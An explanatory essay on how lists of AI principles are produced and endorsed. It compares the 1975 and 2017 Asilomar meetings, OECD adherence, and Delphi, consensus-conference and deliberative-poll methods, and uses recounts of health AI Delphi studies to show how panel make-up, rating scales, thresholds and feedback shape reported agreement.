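# How lists of AI principles are produced and what endorsing them signals

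## What a list of AI principles is and how groups reach one

A list of AI principles, or principle set, is a published list of short general statements about how people should build, use or govern artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, international organisations, expert groups and campaigners have issued hundreds of these lists, most since 2016. Many issuers present their list as a consensus of researchers, member states, an industry or the public.

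The entries are brief and easy to read. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* has six, and the one on fairness is: "AI systems should treat all people fairly." The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 and comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The seventh is "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, lists five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its accountability principle begins, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". "AI actors" means the organisations and people with an active part in an AI system's life, including those who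 deploy or operate it.

Few people would disagree with any of these. It is much harder to work out what would count as breaking one. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and one group of applicants repays less often than another. The bank can apply the same cut-off to every applicant, or it can approve the same share of each group. It generally can't do both, and a reasonable person could defend either as treating people fairly. Turning a general principle into a rule that settles a particular case is called specification, and issuers mostly leave it for later. (The OECD's governing council, for instance, instructed one of its committees to write practical guidance.)

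Issuers have different reasons for writing a list. A company can use one to tell its engineers and customers what it is aiming for. The OECD wanted a stable policy environment that would build trust in AI and so encourage people to adopt it. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, observe that issuers often offer principles as a flexible alternative to regulation, or as a prototype for it, while critics see the same lists as a way for developers to sidestep regulation and public scrutiny. Both views could be true of the same list. In a 2024 review of its own Recommendation, the OECD concluded that the text had become a useful reference for national policymaking. If that is right, it fits the "prototype" reading, but we can infer little from it about lists that companies write for themselves.

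Endorsement here means any public act of support for a list of principles: a vote, a signature, formal adoption by an organisation, or adherence by a government. Some of these acts require much more of the endorser than others. Anyone can sign the Asilomar AI Principles through a web form, and the Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures. A government that adheres to the OECD Recommendation takes on no legal duty, but the OECD treats adherence as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to follow the Recommendation.

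### From Asilomar to the AI summits

The best-known precedent for specialists drawing up their own rules comes from biology. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some of them feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying drug resistance or cancer genes. In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until a conference could consider the risks. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. It drew 140 scientists by Blue and Hogan's count, along with a handful of lawyers and journalists.

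Working groups presented reports over the first three days of the meeting. The organising committee spent the last night writing a provisional statement, and the participants had until noon the next day to decide on it. Someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph. Berg, who was chairing, said he preferred something more informal, though he took several shows of hands along the way. He called for a show of hands on the whole statement as the lunch bell rang. Participants had amended the text from the floor by then, and the geneticist Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it. The following day, a new advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major public funder of medical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The organisers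 redrafted the statement after the meeting, and the final version appeared in June.

Berg thought the exercise a success, and on its own terms it was. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), he pointed to hundreds of millions of later experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and argued that scientists won public trust because they raised the alarm about their own work. But he doubted that the same format would work where money or deep ethical and religious disagreement was involved. Blue and Hogan recount that other veterans had come to a similar view at a follow-up workshop in 2000, where participants agreed that commercial interests and polarised opinion had made the original model unsuitable. Another objection is that the format is undemocratic, because the people who develop a technology decide which of its risks are discussed. All of these worries apply to AI at least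 as strongly, since the companies that build it have enormous sums at stake.

Research ethics supplied a different model. After the US Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, an eleven-member commission of physicians, lawyers, ethicists and others worked for nearly four years on the ethics of experiments on people. Its *Belmont Report* of April 1979 rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. The commissioners chose general principles because the existing codes consisted of rules that often failed to cover complex situations and sometimes conflicted. They warned, however, that their principles could not always "resolve beyond dispute particular ethical problems". They gave the example of research in prisons, where respect for persons seems to require both that prisoners be free to volunteer and that they be protected,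 because prison conditions may push them into volunteering. On justice, the commissioners listed five widely accepted ways to share out benefits and burdens (equally, or by need, effort, contribution to society or merit), which can give different answers.

Many lists of AI principles appeared between about 2016 and 2021. The Future of Life Institute held its January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, taking the location and name from a 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. The organisers set a consensus threshold of 90 per cent, meaning that an item counted as agreed only if at least that share of the group approved it. Amnesty International helped to launch the Toronto Declaration, a European Union expert group wrote guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and the Montréal Declaration came out of a wider consultation. In May 2019 ministers adopted the OECD Recommendation, the first intergovernmental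 standard on AI, and a month later the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own recommendation in 2021.

Since 2023 the emphasis has moved towards declarations and promises. Governments have signed joint statements at a series of AI summits, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Companies have made voluntary commitments, notably at the White House in July 2023, that cover specific practices as well as general values. Commitments to specific practices are in principle easier to check than statements about fairness, although Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* (2023) is the company's own account of its progress.

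### Delphi panels, consensus conferences and deliberative polls

Organisers who want a more orderly process than a show of hands can borrow structured methods that researchers in medicine and political science have used for decades.

The Delphi method is a survey of a chosen panel, usually of experts, in two or more rounds. Members answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the group's answers, known as controlled feedback, and each member answers again, either keeping or revising the earlier judgement. If the subject is a set of principles, the panellists rate candidate statements, which gives the organisers a score for each one and a list of those that enough people approved. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, drew on twelve reviews that together covered 883 Delphi studies. Two or three rounds were typical.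 Panels ranged from 3 to 731 people, though the average was usually in the low to middle double digits. In a variant called the policy Delphi, the organisers want to learn how far apart the panellists are rather than bring them to consensus.

A consensus conference is a meeting at which a panel hears evidence and writes a joint statement. The NIH developed the expert form, and its panels produced more than 160 statements on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013, according to NIH's *Consensus Development Program*. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* describes a panel of 12 to 16 people who have no financial or career interest in the topic and have never published or taken a public position on it. They include clinicians, statisticians, and others such as ethicists and representatives of the public. The panellists listen to about 21 speakers over a day and a half, with open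 discussion in between, and draft a statement that same afternoon and evening. They present it to the audience the next morning and may revise it in private after hearing the comments. People with strong views on the topic therefore give evidence but don't write the conclusions, whereas at Asilomar in 1975 largely the same people did both.

In the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised on new technologies, began using this format with ordinary citizens. In the Danish version, as Hendriks describes it in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (2005), the organisers select ten to twenty-five people at random within categories such as sex. These citizens spend two weekends learning about the topic, writing the questions for the conference and choosing the presenters from a list. A four-day conference follows, with two days of hearings and two days in which the citizens write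 a report and present it to decision-makers. The Board held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. The panel is supposed to talk until its members share an understanding, which *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) contrasts with taking a majority vote or striking a bargain. An outsider who has only the finished report may struggle to tell whether it came from a shared understanding, a vote or a bargain.

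In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, send its members balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to competing experts and politicians. They then ask the original questions again and report the percentages from before and after. Participants don't have to agree. The political scientist James Fishkin came up with the format in 1988, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* At a London event in 2010, the share of participants who wanted full disclosure of politicians' and officials' communications with lobbyists fell from 89 per cent to 59 per cent after the discussions. The Stanford centre that runs the method regards the second set of answers as what the public would conclude if it were better informed. That is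 an extrapolation from one weekend, and the briefing materials and moderators could affect the answers a good deal.

### Four things people call consensus

When organisers announce a consensus, they may mean any of the following:

- Each member believes the statement.
- Each member accepts it as the group's position. This is group acceptance, and a member can give it without believing the statement.
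- Nobody objects.
- Each member undertakes to act on it.

These can easily differ. For example, a panel of hospital staff might be about to publish the invented principle "A doctor should confirm every AI diagnosis before a hospital acts on it."

A radiologist on the panel thinks the principle is wrong because, for some scans, the software does better alone and patients will die waiting for a doctor. She argues her case and loses, but she accepts the principle as the panel's published position without believing it, because she would rather the panel have one clear view than none. A statistician also has doubts, but he has a train to catch and keeps quiet when the chair asks for objections, so we can say little more than that he didn't object. One hospital director fully believes the principle but refuses to promise anything, because her hospital has no doctor on site at night. Another director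 considers the whole idea a waste of time, but he makes a commitment because his insurer wants one, and he will probably keep it.

The chair can truthfully report that nobody objected to the final text. A newspaper could easily turn this into "experts agree that doctors must check AI diagnoses", although at least two of the four do not hold that view.

Something similar happened with real scientists in 1974, when many biologists were unhappy about the pause on recombinant DNA experiments and doubted that the dangers were real. Berg recalled that the moratorium was still "universally observed". Compliance was what mattered to anyone worried about an escaped bacterium, but it was very weak evidence of what biologists believed about the risk.

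The methods also differ in which of the four they can detect. Anonymous Delphi ratings come closest to measuring belief, although a panellist who moves towards the group's average in the second round may have learned something or may have given way. A consensus conference produces a joint text, which directly records group acceptance. A deliberative poll records individual opinions but produces no group position. Adherence to the OECD Recommendation is a soft commitment to act.

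Signatures are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute invites visitors to its page to demonstrate their support for the Asilomar AI Principles, and a person might do so because they believe in all 23, sympathize with most of them, or firmly intend to change how a laboratory works. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. As Blue and Hogan note, the letter appealed to the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles, particularly the one on planning for advanced AI with commensurate care and resources. That principle doesn't mention a pause. Presumably only some of the people who signed it in 2017 would have supported one, and we can't tell from their signatures how many. Any set of principles presented as a consensus raises the same questions of what its endorsers agreed to and how an outsider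 could tell.

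## Rating candidate principles in rounds: the Delphi method

The approval percentages from a Delphi depend on choices the organisers made before and between the rounds, even though the figures look much more exact than a show of hands. A different team could reasonably have made almost any of those choices differently.

Most of the evidence about those choices comes from medicine. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 health studies from 2018 to early 2021 whose organisers sought consensus. People probably rate statements about AI ethics in much the same way as statements about patient care. Results are harder to check for principles, though. We can eventually check a panel's forecast, but no event will show that a panel was right to approve "AI systems should be transparent", so we have little to go on except how the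 organisers ran the process.

### Choosing the panel

In 78 per cent of the studies in the 2025 review, organisers chose panel members for particular kinds of expertise, and in 29 per cent they asked participants to suggest others. Organisers seldom choose members at random. The median panel had 31 members in the first round and 26 in the last, although one study began with 1,014. About two-thirds of the panels mixed professions or fields, and another quarter also included patients or other people with direct experience of the subject.

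A mixed panel tends to agree on fewer items than a uniform one. This is probably an advantage, because agreement among people with the same training may mostly reflect that training. But a mixed panel's result also depends on how many members each group has. Suppose 90 per cent of developers and 40 per cent of patients would approve a draft principle. A panel of 20 developers and 10 patients would approve it by 22 votes to 8, or 73 per cent. A panel of 10 developers and 20 patients would give it 17 votes out of 30, or 57 per cent. If consensus requires 70 per cent, only the first panel's organisers could announce it, although developers and patients hold the same views in both cases.

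Researchers who choose outcomes for clinical trials regularly find that patients are more likely than health professionals to rate an outcome as essential. According to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to such projects, a single pooled score hides this difference, and it is hard to say what weights would correct for it. Reporting each group's score separately avoids the problem. Schifano and Niederberger advise keeping the groups balanced, with at least ten people in each.

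Results also depend on who is willing to take part. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They wrote to people in a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let experts volunteer through a public form. Everyone needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track, 163 (about one in five) completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are. Panels that rate principles presumably have a similar bias, because people who think ethical recommendations are a waste of time will probably decline to spend three rounds rating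 them.

### Writing the first items

In the classic form of the method, the first items are drawn from panellists' answers to open questions. Only 22 per cent of the studies in the review began this way. Much more often, the organisers wrote the first items themselves and invited comments. This saves everyone time, but it gives the organisers a lot of influence, because panellists can approve only the principles they are shown. Panellists can suggest new principles in the comments, but the organisers decide whether to include them and how to word them.

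In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) warn that ambiguous or leading statements can produce apparent agreement that masks uncertainty. They recommend using neutral language, limiting each item to one idea, and collecting free-text comments in the early rounds, when panellists can still point out a slanted question.

Vague items do not always do well. Schifano and Niederberger cite research in which longer and more abstract statements drew more moderate ratings, apparently because panellists found them harder to judge. They also cite a recommendation from futures research to keep items under about 25 words, and an experiment in which the order of the topics affected the ratings. Organisers can deal with order effects by shuffling the items for each panellist, but only 7 of the 287 studies reported any shuffling.

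### Rating, and deciding what counts as agreement

Panellists usually rate each item on a numbered scale. Five points was the most common length in the review (40 per cent of studies), followed by nine (20 per cent). The organisers then have to decide which ratings count as approval and how many panellists must give them. In 81 per cent of the studies, they defined consensus as percentage agreement. The threshold was 70 per cent in 87 studies, 80 per cent in 67 and 75 per cent in 49, and ranged from 40 to 100 per cent overall.

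The choice of scale can matter as much as the threshold. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked patients waiting for a knee replacement to rate 19 possible goals of the operation, such as less pain or more strength, on each of three scales. The table shows how many goals passed in the first survey, based on 87 patients.

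| Scale | Answers that count as approval | Pass at 70% | Pass at 75% | Pass at 80% | Pass at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point | "main goal" | 15 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| Five-point | "very important" | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine-point | 7, 8 or 9 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 11 |

The same people rated the same goals on both scales, but at a threshold of 80 per cent, an organiser would have reported consensus on one goal with the five-point scale and on 15 with the nine-point scale. Much of the gap probably comes from which ratings counted, shown in the second column. A patient who viewed a goal fairly positively could give it a 7, which counted, or call it "somewhat important", which did not. The scales differed in their labels as well as their number of points, so the experiment can't show the effect of length alone. Organisers often count both "agree" and "strongly agree" on a five-point scale,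 and their results will then probably look more like the nine-point row.

Organisers can also use "consensus" to mean that ratings cluster, whether or not they are favourable. When Saeri and colleagues asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, they required at least 90 per cent of the answers to lie within one point of the median, with more than 60 per cent exactly on it. Suppose that 55 per cent of a panel strongly agrees with a principle and the other 45 per cent agrees. This is 100 per cent agreement by the usual rule, but it isn't consensus under Saeri and colleagues' rule because only 55 per cent gave the median answer. A panel could, however, satisfy their rule by giving a principle nearly unanimous lukewarm ratings. An organiser compiling a list of principles normally wants to know how many people approve, which this rule doesn't measure.

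### Feedback and re-rating

Between rounds, the organisers gave panellists a summary of the whole group's results in 93 per cent of the reviewed studies, reminded them of their own earlier answers in 46 per cent, and showed them results for separate groups of participants in only 6 per cent.

In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) had an unusually large amount of data on how panellists respond to seeing the group's answers. They analysed five Delphis with the same design, one each for psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists and social workers, on which aspects of a person's functioning are relevant when treating schizophrenia. In the first round, 777 professionals answered open questions, and the researchers matched the answers to categories in an international classification. In the second round, panellists judged between 160 and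 184 of these categories as relevant or not. In the third, they judged them again after seeing their own previous answers and the percentage of the panel that had called each category relevant. The last two rounds were completed by 628 people.

Panellists changed only 11.2 per cent of the roughly 107,600 ratings, and half of them changed fewer than 8 per cent of their own. If the feedback for a category was 75 per cent or more, the share of panellists calling it relevant tended to rise in the next round. If the feedback was lower, the share tended to fall. The movement was larger the further the feedback was from 75 per cent. The odds of a rise were 15.3 times as high for categories at or above 75 per cent as for those below it (95 per cent confidence interval 10.2 to 23.0).

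The odds ratio of 15 describes how often agreement rose, not how far. In categories with at least 75 per cent agreement, the average panellist switched to the majority view on 5.5 per cent of them and away from it on 3.7 per cent, a net gain of roughly two percentage points. That is enough to raise an item from 79 per cent agreement past a threshold of 80, but it won't unite a divided panel. The effect on dissenters looks larger, since panellists had on average disagreed with the majority on about 12 per cent of these categories and gave up nearly half of those disagreements.

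Barrios and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the panel that called a category relevant, so a fall from 30 to 20 per cent counted as shrinking agreement even though the panel was converging on leaving the category out. The categories that lost support after starting between 50 and 75 per cent are more surprising, because a majority had favoured them. Barrios and colleagues suggest this happened because they had told panellists that the final list should be as short as possible while still covering patients' needs. A panellist who saw 60 per cent next to a borderline category might reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth including. Organisers of a list of principles often want a short list too, so their panels could easily respond the same way, but a panel without that instruction might behave differently.

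The researchers also did not assign the feedback at random. A category received a high percentage because many professionals already thought it relevant, and such categories may look better on a second reading anyway, while marginal ones may look worse. The shares would then move apart even if nobody paid attention to the feedback. Chance alone is a poor explanation, since random changes of mind would tend to pull very high shares down and very low shares up. But we can't say how much of the pattern comes from the feedback and how much from the quality of the categories. To find out, the researchers would have needed to give some panellists different feedback, or none, on the same categories.

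Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, randomised participants in three projects, on bowel cancer surgery, oesophageal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction. Patients and health professionals rated, from 1 to 9, what researchers should measure or what surgeons should tell patients about an operation. Before the second round, half of the participants saw only their own group's scores, while the other half saw the patients' and professionals' scores side by side.

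Participants in both arms changed about the same number of ratings (around half, in most groups) by about the same amount. But between 3 and 22 per cent of the items were kept under one kind of feedback and not the other, depending on the project and on whether patients or professionals were rating. Patients and professionals also agreed more often on whether to keep an item when they saw both sets of scores. They agreed in 74 per cent of cases instead of 65 in the bowel cancer project, 94 instead of 82 in the breast project and 78 instead of 65 in the oesophageal project.

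For example, patients in the bowel cancer project initially gave passing blood an average score of 7, and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79 per cent of the patients who had seen only patients' scores rated it as essential, against 55 per cent of those who had also seen the professionals' scores. The threshold was 70 per cent, so whether the item met it depended on which scores patients saw. Other results are harder to explain. Professionals had rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients had, yet only 56 per cent of the patients who saw the professionals' scores called it essential, against 74 per cent of those who did not. With only about 40 patients in each group, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

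Schifano and Niederberger report that MacLennan and colleagues later ran another randomised Delphi with different feedback strategies and could not confirm the effects that Brookes and colleagues had observed. Feedback can probably change which items survive, since it did so in three projects, but an organiser shouldn't count on a particular effect in a new panel.

Organisers could instead leave out the numbers and pass on only the panellists' reasons. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared reasons alone with reasons plus summary statistics. Experts changed their opinions to a similar degree in both conditions. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, however, agreement developed differently, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw reasons alone. More experts dropped out when they were also shown statistics. Organisers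 who hope to announce a consensus therefore have some incentive to show statistics, though giving only reasons might better reveal where experts disagree.

Barrios and colleagues recommend setting the threshold at 75 per cent because the direction of change reversed there in their data. This seems a fairly weak reason. If feedback does push scores away from 75 per cent, that threshold will leave few borderline items and make opinion look more clear-cut than it was. The first-round scores are useful here, since panellists gave them before they learned what the others thought.

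### Deciding when to stop

Organisers held three rounds in 54 per cent of the reviewed studies and two in 36 per cent. They stopped after a preset number of rounds in 30 per cent of studies and once the panel had reached consensus in 23 per cent, and they checked that ratings had stabilised in only 9 per cent. For 46 per cent, Schifano and Niederberger couldn't tell why the organisers had stopped. Stopping at consensus is the most worrying of these rules, because if ratings drift towards the majority over time, an organiser who keeps adding rounds has a good chance of eventually getting enough items to pass.

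Some panellists also drop out between rounds. Among panels that did not grow, the last round was on average 19 per cent smaller than the first. Dropout can distort the result if the people who leave are not typical, and several researchers suspect that those with minority views are more likely to go. Suppose that 22 members of a 30-person panel approve an item, which is 73 per cent. If four of the eight dissenters don't return, the same 22 votes make 85 per cent, and the item passes an 80 per cent threshold without anyone changing their mind.

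Organisers can reduce the problem by inviting everyone to every round, including people who missed the previous one. In an experiment that Schifano and Niederberger cite, the response rate was 61 per cent under this policy and 46 per cent when the organisers invited only those who had answered the round before.

### A health AI Delphi, recounted

In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026) used a two-round Delphi to produce recommendations on medical AI that learns from data patients generate, such as questionnaires about their own health and readings from wearable devices. They drafted the first items from the literature and grouped them under five headings: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), justice, and transparency and accountability.

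The organisers invited 35 experts, and 23 completed the first round. Four more joined for the second, bringing the panel to 27. Twenty-one of them were in Portugal. Nine were professors or researchers, eight worked for technology companies and two represented patients. The organisers had also invited outside legal scholars and ethicists, but none could take part. The panel rated 63 items from 1 to 5, and an item passed if at least 80 per cent of the members chose "agree" or "strongly agree", a threshold the organisers had set in advance. Fifty-five items passed.

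They published the final percentage for every item, so we can work out the results under other thresholds. With 27 members, each vote is worth 3.7 percentage points.

| Threshold | Votes needed out of 27 | Items that pass out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19 | 62 |
| 75% | 21 | 57 |
| 80% (the one used) | 22 | 55 |
| 90% | 25 | 36 |

Any of the first three thresholds would have been a normal choice. At 70 per cent, the panel would have approved everything except a recommendation to publish regular public reports on how AI systems perform. At 90 per cent, it would have rejected more than a third of the items it approved.

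A single vote would have changed the result for five of the items. Two failed with 21 votes (77.8 per cent). Three passed with 22 votes (81.5 per cent), including a clear procedure for telling patients about data breaches. Four people joined the panel between the rounds, and their votes alone could have decided any of the five. We can't tell whether they did, because the survey was anonymous and the researchers could not link a person's answers across rounds.

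This kind of anonymity also meant that the organisers could not link panellists' responses between rounds and remind them of their earlier ratings. Nor do the organisers mention showing panellists the group's ratings in the second round. The panel saw 23 of the 63 items only once in their final form, because those items were added or modified after the first round. Nobody can tell whether or how much opinions changed between rounds. For most purposes it seems safest to treat the percentages as the results of a single survey of 27 people who had helped to improve the questions.

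A sceptic might suspect that the panel approved the easy items but not those that would burden somebody. Some of the eight failures fit this. The panel failed to agree on public performance reports (66.7 per cent), letting patients contest AI-generated decisions (70.4 per cent) and telling people how developers had used their data (74.1 per cent). Each of these would give outsiders some power over the organisation that runs the system. More of the panel also supported "dynamic" consent (88.9 per cent) than a periodic review of consent arrangements (74.1 per cent), which would create regular work.

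However, cost alone doesn't separate the items that passed from those that failed. Several demanding items passed comfortably. A patient's right to an explanation of AI recommendations had 88.9 per cent support, and the right to withdraw consent at any time had 85.2 per cent. Having qualified professionals review AI-driven decisions could be very expensive, yet it had 92.6 per cent support. Some items that failed would require little, such as assessing benefits from the points of view of patients, providers and administrators (77.8 per cent) and using AI to help patients analyse their own data (70.4 per cent).

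Publicity might be a slightly better explanation. Of the panellists, 92.6 per cent supported documenting model performance and sharing it with "relevant stakeholders", but 66.7 per cent supported publishing performance reports for everyone. Seringa and colleagues suggest that panellists may have worried about feasibility, intellectual property or the public misreading technical information. Nine panellists withheld support from the public reports and eight worked for technology companies, but the survey was anonymous, so no one can check how many people were in both groups. Publicity also doesn't explain why the item on contesting decisions failed.

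Wording can help an item win agreement. Three of the successful items recommend regulation or audits but add that these should not stifle or hinder innovation, and all three received at least 92.6 per cent. A panellist who wants strict audits can agree with such an item, and so can one who thinks most audits stifle innovation, though the two would presumably disagree about an actual audit.

Seringa and colleagues propose that organisations with limited resources treat the eight recommendations with unanimous support as the minimum. This reads too much into the scores, because the panellists only said whether they agreed with each recommendation. Nobody asked them to rank the recommendations or to say which they would give up. Everyone can agree that staff need cybersecurity training without thinking that it matters more than telling patients about a breach.

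### How FUTURE-AI arrived at 30 recommendations

In *FUTURE-AI*, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) describe a longer process with many more people. Their consortium formed in 2021 to write a guideline for trustworthy AI in health care and grew to 117 experts from 50 countries. The BMJ, a leading medical journal, published the guideline as *FUTURE-AI* (2025).

The organisers fixed six principles before the rating began. They sorted the requirements they found in the literature into six clusters and named them fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability, whose initials spell FUTURE. They put some other familiar ideas under these principles, such as accountability under traceability and safety under robustness. In a later survey, most experts thought the six principles were adequate, but some wanted room for privacy, social questions and regulation. The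 organisers added a category called "General". The acronym left few other options, since dropping a principle or adding a seventh would have spoiled it.

Eighteen experts from European projects on medical imaging, working in six groups of three, then drafted the recommendations. After removing overlaps they had 55. The consortium expanded to 72 members, who rated each draft from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". The organisers kept recommendations with more than 90 per cent agreement, merged some of them, and discarded those that attracted a lot of negative feedback, mostly ones that prescribed specific methods. This left 22 recommendations and 16 points of contention. In the next round the scope widened from imaging to health care in general, and a new category with its own recommendations was added, which brought the total to 30.

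Further rounds dealt with wording and brought in 44 more experts, including patient advocates and regulatory specialists. Lekadir and colleagues call the process a modified Delphi, but some of it was closer to a committee negotiating a text. In June 2023 they held four online meetings to settle the remaining disagreements. One proposal was that third parties should carry out the clinical evaluation of AI tools. The experts judged this impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited, and it isn't among the final 30. Nasa and colleagues caution that such meetings are particularly vulnerable to pressure to conform, which anonymity would otherwise reduce.

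Both decisions are defensible, because a guideline that names a particular technique may be out of date within two years, and a small clinic may have no suitable third party to call on. But an outsider could check for specific methods and outside evaluation, so by removing them the organisers made the guideline easier to agree with and to meet. They could instead have kept both and let the experts mark them "recommended" rather than "highly recommended". Testing explanations with the people who will use them, for example, is only "recommended", even for tools that are ready for clinical use.

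In the final vote, every recommendation had less than 5 per cent disagreement. This is good evidence that the consortium's members accepted the finished text, but it doesn't show how many would have preferred a version with third-party evaluation, which was no longer on the ballot. Approval of a recommendation could also have been far below 95 per cent if the final ballot had options like "neutral", "did not understand" and "no opinion", which the external experts had in an earlier round.

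### What a Delphi report has to disclose

Organisers of Delphi studies often leave out information that readers need. Schifano and Niederberger considered 490 papers in full and excluded 194 because they couldn't tell whether the study met the basic definition of a Delphi or how the organisers had determined consensus. Organisers reported defining consensus in advance in only 36 per cent of the 287 remaining papers, and didn't make the timing clear in 61 per cent.

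For a figure such as "85 per cent agreed" to mean much, a report needs to include at least:

- whom the organisers invited, who took part, and how many people from each group answered in each round;
- who wrote the items, their exact wording, and what happened to any that the organisers merged, reworded or dropped;
- the rating scale, which answers counted as approval, and how the organisers treated neutral and missing answers;
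- the threshold, and whether they chose it before they saw any ratings;
- what feedback panellists received;
- the votes for every item in every round, including the items that failed;
- why the process stopped when it did.

The votes are probably the most valuable entry. A reader can use them to apply a different threshold, as in the recount above, and to see how much of the agreement existed before any feedback. If the organisers can also track individual panellists by code number, they can report how many changed their minds and whether the dissenters left, without naming anyone.

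Nasa and colleagues argue that items which never reach consensus are signs of real division among experts, and that organisers should report them as rigorously as the rest. Saeri and colleagues published their data and tried to explain why their experts disagreed. They thought the disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks came largely from gaps in the evidence, which further research could in principle fill. They thought disputes over who is responsible were mostly about values, such as how much to blame a company that supplies computing power for somebody else's system. Statements of principle are largely of this second kind, so a panel that is still divided after three rounds may have a real disagreement that more evidence would not settle.

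## Voting at a conference: the Asilomar principles and the 90 per cent rule

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute used a conference to produce a list of AI principles more quickly than a series of questionnaires would. AI researchers and other specialists met at Asilomar for a long weekend, argued over a draft, and answered a survey on each principle at the end. A principle needed at least 90 per cent agreement to stay on the list, well above the 70 to 80 per cent usual for Delphi panels.

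### Drafting the list

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They wanted to find the AI community's shared vision for the technology, if it had one. They began with reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, made a long list of views on how to manage it, and reduced this to a set of draft principles by looking for overlaps. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily in response.

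At the conference, small breakout groups went through the draft. They wrote several new principles, improved others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) has two breakout sessions of two hours each, so a group that tried to cover 23 principles would have had about ten minutes for each, though the groups may have divided them up. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle, and 23 principles reached the threshold.

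The organisers don't mention a second vote, so attendees, unlike Delphi panellists, probably couldn't move towards the majority after seeing the scores. But they had just spent two days hearing each other's opinions in person, which could have had a similar effect.

### What the organisers left out

In their account, the organisers don't report how many candidates failed, how many people answered the final survey, or what each principle scored. They also don't give the wording of the losing versions or the answers people could choose from.

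How much agreement the 23 principles show depends on how many candidates the attendees turned down. Three rejections would mean they agreed on nearly everything in front of them, while sixty would mean they agreed on only a small part of it. The technology site Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious, but that is little evidence of how many candidates failed.

Published figures for attendance also differ. About 160 people attended, and Blue and Hogan's figure of over 1,000 is almost certainly a mistake. The caption to the conference's group photograph, which Conn reproduces, lists 157 people: 83 standing (one marked with a question mark), 58 sitting and 16 who missed the picture. It omits at least two speakers, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Rao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who both have entries in the conference booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *Participants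 & Attendees* (2017).

If all 159 attendees voted, a principle needed 144 votes. If only 100 voted, it needed 90, or 57 per cent of the attendees. The organisers write that each principle had the support of 90 per cent of "the conference participants". Taken literally, this means 144 votes, but nobody can confirm it without the turnout.

### From 23 votes to one list

The organisers asked attendees about each principle separately, so the share who supported all 23 could have been far below 90 per cent. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) describes the principles as "Developed and agreed by AI leaders and scholars", which most readers would take to mean that those people agreed with the whole list.

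With a round 160 voters and exactly 90 per cent support for each principle, 16 people would have rejected each one, making 368 rejections across all 23. If the same 16 people rejected everything, the other 144 (90 per cent) supported the whole list. But 368 rejections are also enough for every voter to have rejected at least two principles, in which case nobody supported the whole list. If the votes were independent, meaning that a person's view of one principle gave no clue to their view of another, about 9 per cent (0.9 to the 23rd power), or 14 people, would have supported all 23.

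The gap narrows as support for the individual principles rises:

| Support for each of 23 principles | Lowest possible share supporting all 23 | Share if votes are independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 9% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 31% | 95% |
| 97% | 31% | 50% | 97% |
| 99% | 77% | 79% | 99% |

The real votes were probably not independent. Someone who disliked one principle about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) probably disliked others on the same subject, which would raise the share above the figure that assumes independence. Some principles may also have scored well over 90 per cent.

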